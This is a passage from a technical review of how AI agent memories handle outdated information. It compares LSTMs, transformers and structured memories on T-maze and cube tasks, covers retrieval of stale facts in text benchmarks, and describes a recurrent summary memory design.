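Slot3R also reads at most 640 entries per image, so the store can keep growing without making each step slower. Most of these entries come from cells near where the camera is likely pointing, and a few come from the rest of the scene. In the same tests, Point3R ran out of memory at 800 frames, while Slot3R completed 1,000 at about 19 frames per second.

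## When stored information goes out of date

Most of the memories described so far only had to keep what they recorded. In a changing world, an agent also has to notice when something it remembers is no longer true. Shchendrigin and colleagues built two tests of this ability, which they call rewriting. On one of them, an LSTM did better than a transformer and two newer kinds of memory.

### A new signal in every corridor

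The first test, Endless T-Maze, joins up to ten T-mazes in a row, and each corridor begins with a new signal that cancels the previous one. Corridors are at most ten steps long, so the agent never has to remember a signal for long.

The team compared the LSTM with GTrXL, a gated transformer that reads its latest 100 steps, and with two structured memories. Fast and Forgetful Memory (FFM) keeps a matrix of traces that fade exponentially. Stable Hadamard Memory (SHM) also keeps a matrix, and learns which parts to strengthen or weaken. An episode counts as a success only if the agent gets through every corridor:

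| Corridors | LSTM | GTrXL | FFM | SHM | No memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, ten steps long | 100% | 43% | 100% | 84% | 50% |
| 3, ten steps long | 100% | 17% | 100% | 93% | 16% |
| 5, ten steps long | 69% | 19% | 100% | 52% | 4% |
| 10, ten steps long | 83% | 2% | 73% | 2% | 0% |
| 1, random length up to ten | 100% | 57% | 100% | 91% | 24% |
| 3, random length up to ten | 98% | 16% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
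| 10, random length up to ten | 100% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The LSTM succeeded every time in 13 of the 16 settings tested. FFM did about as well when all corridors had the same length, but it failed completely in some of the settings with random lengths.

Some of the low scores have causes other than poor rewriting. The transformer did no better than guessing in a single corridor, where there is nothing to rewrite and the signal is well within its 100 steps. The team attributes this to unstable training when rewards are infrequent. FFM scored 0% with three random corridors. An agent that walked to each junction and guessed would score 12.5%, so FFM must also have had trouble with walking or turning. In chains of three or five corridors, SHM and the transformer typically got through all but one, which still counts as a failure.

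To find out whether gates explain the LSTM's success, the team also tested a GRU and a plain recurrent network without gates. The ungated network succeeded in only a few settings, the same ones where FFM and SHM had some success. The GRU generalized to numbers of corridors it hadn't seen in training and, to a limited extent, to new corridor lengths. The LSTM generalized best to new lengths. After training on random lengths of up to five steps, it still had some success in ten-step corridors.

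Training on a single length gave much worse results. In *ALER*, Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026) trained an LSTM on ten corridors of exactly ten steps. Its success rate fell below 50% in 20-step corridors and to zero in 30-step ones. The LSTM may have learned to count to ten before turning, in which case it could have failed even though its state still held the signal. Their new agent, ALER, adds ten memory slots to an LSTM and can replace the contents of a slot in one step. After the same training, it succeeded every time in corridors of up to 30 steps.

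### Why a forget gate suits this task

When a new signal arrives, an LSTM can set its forget gate near 0 and its input gate near 1, which replaces the old value at once. For the rest of the corridor, it can reverse these settings to keep the value almost unchanged.

A memory that fades at a fixed rate can't do this. Suppose it adds +1 for "right" and −1 for "left", and multiplies its contents by $\gamma$ at every step. The agent sees three "right" signals, ten steps apart, and then a "left" ten steps later. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the old signals still add up to 2.46 when the new one arrives, so the memory holds +1.46 and the agent turns the wrong way. With $\gamma = 0.9$, they add up to only 0.51, so the memory holds −0.49 and the agent turns the correct way. But if the corridors are two steps long, the same rate leaves 2.00 of the old signals, and the agent turns the wrong way again. A single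 rate can therefore work at one length and fail at another, which fits FFM's difficulty with random lengths.

A network can also handle outdated information without a forget gate. In the follow-up, Shchendrigin and colleagues tested S5, a state-space model whose stored values fade at rates that don't depend on its input. Its success rate was at least 80% in all 16 settings, while the LSTM's lowest was 69%. S5 stores many numbers that fade at different rates, and its nonlinear layers can compare them to identify the newest signal.

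Successful rewriting also doesn't require erasing the old signal. The team trained a simple classifier to read ALER's LSTM state at the end of 50-step corridors, and it recovered the previous corridor's signal with 98% accuracy. The LSTM had kept both signals in a form that let the agent tell them apart.

How the memories rank also depends on the task. In a variant from the follow-up, markers along a single corridor can reverse the meaning of the first signal or cancel the next marker. Across five versions of this variant, the gated transformer succeeded in 92 to 100% of trials and the LSTM in 78 to 100%.

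### Cubes that change places

In the second test, Color-Cubes, the agent has to visit coloured cubes on a grid in a given order. It sees their colours only at the start of each stage and when a cube jumps to another square. In the hardest version, the update after a jump leaves out the colours, so the agent has to work out which cube moved.

With one cube and nothing to rewrite, the transformer and both structured memories succeeded every time, but the LSTM succeeded in 52% of trials. With three cubes on a 5×5 grid, every agent scored zero, even when updates included the colours.

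Lack of capacity can't explain the zeros, because three cubes can occupy 25 squares in only 13,800 ways, which takes less than 14 bits to record. Long delays can't explain them either. A cube jumped with 30% probability at each step, so a new update arrived every three or four steps on average. Testing an agent that always saw the colours would have shown whether this training could solve the task at all, but the team did not do this.

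Neither test included an archive of past observations. FFM and SHM are matrices of fixed size, so they are closer to an LSTM's state than to a robot's saved video. The follow-up added the DNC, a memory with only 16 separate slots. The DNC succeeded in single corridors of fixed length and almost never elsewhere. The transformer's 100-step window comes closest to an archive, but the transformer had not learned even the single corridor. The LSTM's advantage in Endless T-Maze has therefore been shown only against other limited memories.

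### A mug that moves three times

An archive has a different problem, because it keeps old information after new information arrives. Suppose a robot sees a red mug on a shelf at 9:00, on a desk at 10:00, on a windowsill at 11:00 and in the sink at 12:00. At 13:00 someone asks where the mug is.

A memory that overwrites the mug's location has one entry, the sink. A search by similarity finds four images of a red mug, and nothing in the question favours the latest. If all four match equally well, the search has a one-in-four chance of picking the right one. The table compares the two approaches, along with a search that also uses time stamps:

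| Memory | Where is the mug now? | Where was it at 10:30? | If the robot sees a similar mug in the bedroom at 12:30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwriting | sink | no record | may replace "sink" with "bedroom" |
| Similarity alone | any of the four places | any of the four places | may also answer "bedroom" |
| Similarity and time stamps | sink | desk | may answer "bedroom", but "sink" is still on record |

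Murshed (2026), in *StaleBench*, measured this problem with text instead of images. The test used 468 facts that had changed over time, such as which team a cyclist rides for. Similarity search ranked an outdated version first for 53% of the questions. Putting the newer of the two best matches first fixed most of these errors, but it did not always help the language model that had to answer from the top five results:

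| How the memory worked | Current fact ranked first | Correct answers without dates | Correct answers with dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity alone | 46.4% | 55.8% | 95.9% |
| Newer of the two best matches first | 92.5% | 32.9% | 95.7% |
| Overwriting facts about the same name | 97.2% | 97.9% | 97.9% |

The answers in the table come from the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5. Not every model shows the drop, since GLM-4.6 improved from 61.1% to 67.7% when the newer match came first. But both models did much better when the text showed the year of each fact.

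Another comparison confirms that the outdated entries caused the errors. Murshed built two memories that agreed on the top-ranked statement for every question, but one also kept outdated versions of the statements. Qwen2.5 answered 32.7% of questions correctly with the outdated versions present and 98.3% without them. Adding dates closed the gap, so an archive can keep its old entries if the model is also given the date each one was recorded.

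A time stamp shows when the robot saw something, but not whether the observation still holds. Chiang and colleagues' office robot relied on a tour that was months old, and the shelf was still in place. Lowering every entry's score at the same rate as it ages would repeat the problem of a fixed fading rate in a recurrent memory, because mugs move more often than shelves. In Murshed's test, this method ranked the current fact first for 78.4% of the questions, less often than preferring the newer of the two best matches.

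### Rules for replacing entries

Overwriting works only if the system recognises that two entries concern the same thing. When later statements used a shortened name, such as "Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard", Murshed's method of matching exact names ranked the current fact first in only 16.9% of cases. A robot faces a similar problem when it sees the mug from a new angle or sees another mug like it.

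*EmbodiedMemory-Bench* (2026) describes a system that combines overwriting with an archive. One part records the latest known location of each object and replaces it when the object moves. A second part stores past actions and their outcomes in order. A third links objects to rooms, so that a mug in the kitchen and one in the bedroom remain separate. If the ordered record includes the mug's moves, such a system could answer both questions in the example.

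A system can also keep an old entry and mark it as outdated, but its search must then use the mark. In Murshed's test, Graphiti, a memory system for language models, correctly marked 157 of 179 outdated facts, but its default search didn't use the marks. The default search ranked the current fact first in 34.7% of cases, which rose to 83.3% when Murshed changed the search to put valid facts first.

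Deciding when to remove an entry is harder if the robot has no newer sighting of the object. In *Memory Is Not Ground Truth* (2026), a robot returned six times to each of eight places where it had seen an object. After the team removed the objects, a vision-language model correctly classified them as absent in all 48 views. But it had also classified three blue chairs as absent in all six views of each chair while they were still there. A rule that deletes an entry after six misses would have deleted the valid entries for these three chairs.

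### When memory contradicts the present

An agent may trust an old entry even when it can see that the entry is wrong. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *When Memory Lies*, had GPT-4o cross an 8×8 grid of ice and deadly holes. Its memory listed every square as safe or dangerous, but about 9 of the 64 entries were wrong because those squares had since changed. GPT-4o also received the current grid as text.

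The agent died in 74.4% of episodes with the memory and in 28.0% without it. When the model first checked the entries against the current grid and removed those it judged outdated, the death rate fell to 31.6%. The current grid already showed everything the agent needed, whereas a robot that can't see the next room must rely on memory for what is there. The memory in this test could therefore do harm but had little chance to help.

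The check also depends on good vision. When the models received the grid as an image, their scores for finding outdated entries ranged from 0.067 to 0.887, where 1 is perfect. The lowest-scoring model had done well with text.

A question that assumes outdated information can also lead a memory system to retrieve the wrong entry. In an example from *STALE* (2026), a user who had moved from Seattle to Austin asked for resources in a Seattle neighbourhood. The system ranked the old Seattle entry first and the best Austin entry tenth, and its answer began with advice about Seattle. The same system had answered correctly when asked directly whether the user still lived in Seattle.

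### A summary that replaces itself

In *Remember Less, Adapt Longer*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) compared a fixed-size memory with growing ones, using the same training method for each. They trained agents on many random rooms and mazes, then froze the weights, so an agent could learn about a new place only through its memory.

Their design, Recurrent Summary Memory (RSM), is a transformer that keeps up to 32 recent steps as separate entries and summarises everything earlier in four vectors of 256 numbers each. When the 32 places are full, it reads the old summary $Z_b$ and the recent steps $X_b$, and writes a new summary:

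$$Z_{b+1} = P\big(W(Z_b, X_b)\big)$$

Here $W$ is the transformer's output and $P$ is a learned linear map. The new summary replaces the old one, and RSM then clears the recent steps.

The team compared RSM with a transformer that keeps its full history, a GRU, and Memo, which adds four summary vectors after each segment and never deletes any. In one task, the agent repeatedly searches a dark room for a hidden key and then a door. In another, it has to reach three goals in order in a maze with scrambled controls. Training tasks lasted at most 500 steps, but the long tests lasted 4,000. The columns for changed places come from tests in which the room changed every 500 steps or the maze every 1,000:

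| Memory | Size after 4,000 steps | Doors, first 500 steps | Doors, last 500 steps | Doors per new room | Maze goals, last 500 steps | Goals per 500 steps, fourth maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSM | 250 KB | 29.1 | 46.0 | 9.4 | 26.6 | 23.0 |
| Full history | 24.6 MB | 27.4 | 28.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| GRU | 3.1 KB | 29.6 | 40.6 | 1.6 | 19.1 | 16.1 |
| Memo | 3.2 MB | 29.6 | 10.6 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
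| RSM with no summary carried over | 250 KB | 2.0 | 2.9 | 1.9 | 19.2 | 17.9 |

Full history had no clear disadvantage within the training length. In a card-counting task, 99.8% of its answers were correct, compared with 98.9% for RSM. All four memories also solved a 128-step T-maze every time.

Both growing memories did much worse than RSM beyond the training length, but outdated information was only part of the reason. The full-history transformer had to read inputs up to eight times longer than any in training, while RSM never read more than 40 entries at once. In the unchanged maze, clearing Memo's memory after every attempt raised its score from 1.8 goals to 22.2, so its accumulated summaries were lowering its score. The same change did not help the full-history transformer. Neither agent selected entries by time or relevance before reading them, so these results don't show how an archive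 with a good search would perform.

*Memory Gym* (2023) also found that which model does better can depend on how long a task lasts. A GRU beat a transformer by wide margins in endless tasks, but not in most finite ones.

The harm from outdated information is easier to see in the changing rooms. RSM found a door in 34% of the new rooms, compared with 72% for the version that carried no summary. Information about the old room probably misdirected RSM's search. But once RSM had found the door, it could return many times, so it still completed more doors on average.

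Replacing the summary was also better than adding to it. A variant that added each new summary to the old one completed almost as many doors in an unchanged room, 45.2 in the last 500 steps. But it completed only 1.8 per new room and reached 0.4 goals per 500 steps in the fourth maze. In long maze runs, its summaries drifted steadily in one direction and grew to tens of times the size of RSM's.

To check that the agent used its summary, Wang and colleagues replaced it with one from another room. On its next attempt, the agent went to the other room's key location far more often than it did with its own summary.

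The summary is small. Most of RSM's 250 KB holds the recent steps, and the four vectors contain 1,024 numbers, as many as the state of an LSTM with 512 cells. A single vector of 256 numbers gave 45.3 doors in the last 500 steps, about the same as four. In the card task, the way the summary was trained had a clearer effect. When the team stopped the error signal from passing between segments, accuracy fell from 98.9% to 91.4%. The agent still kept most of the summary's benefit, since accuracy without any summary was 68.0%.
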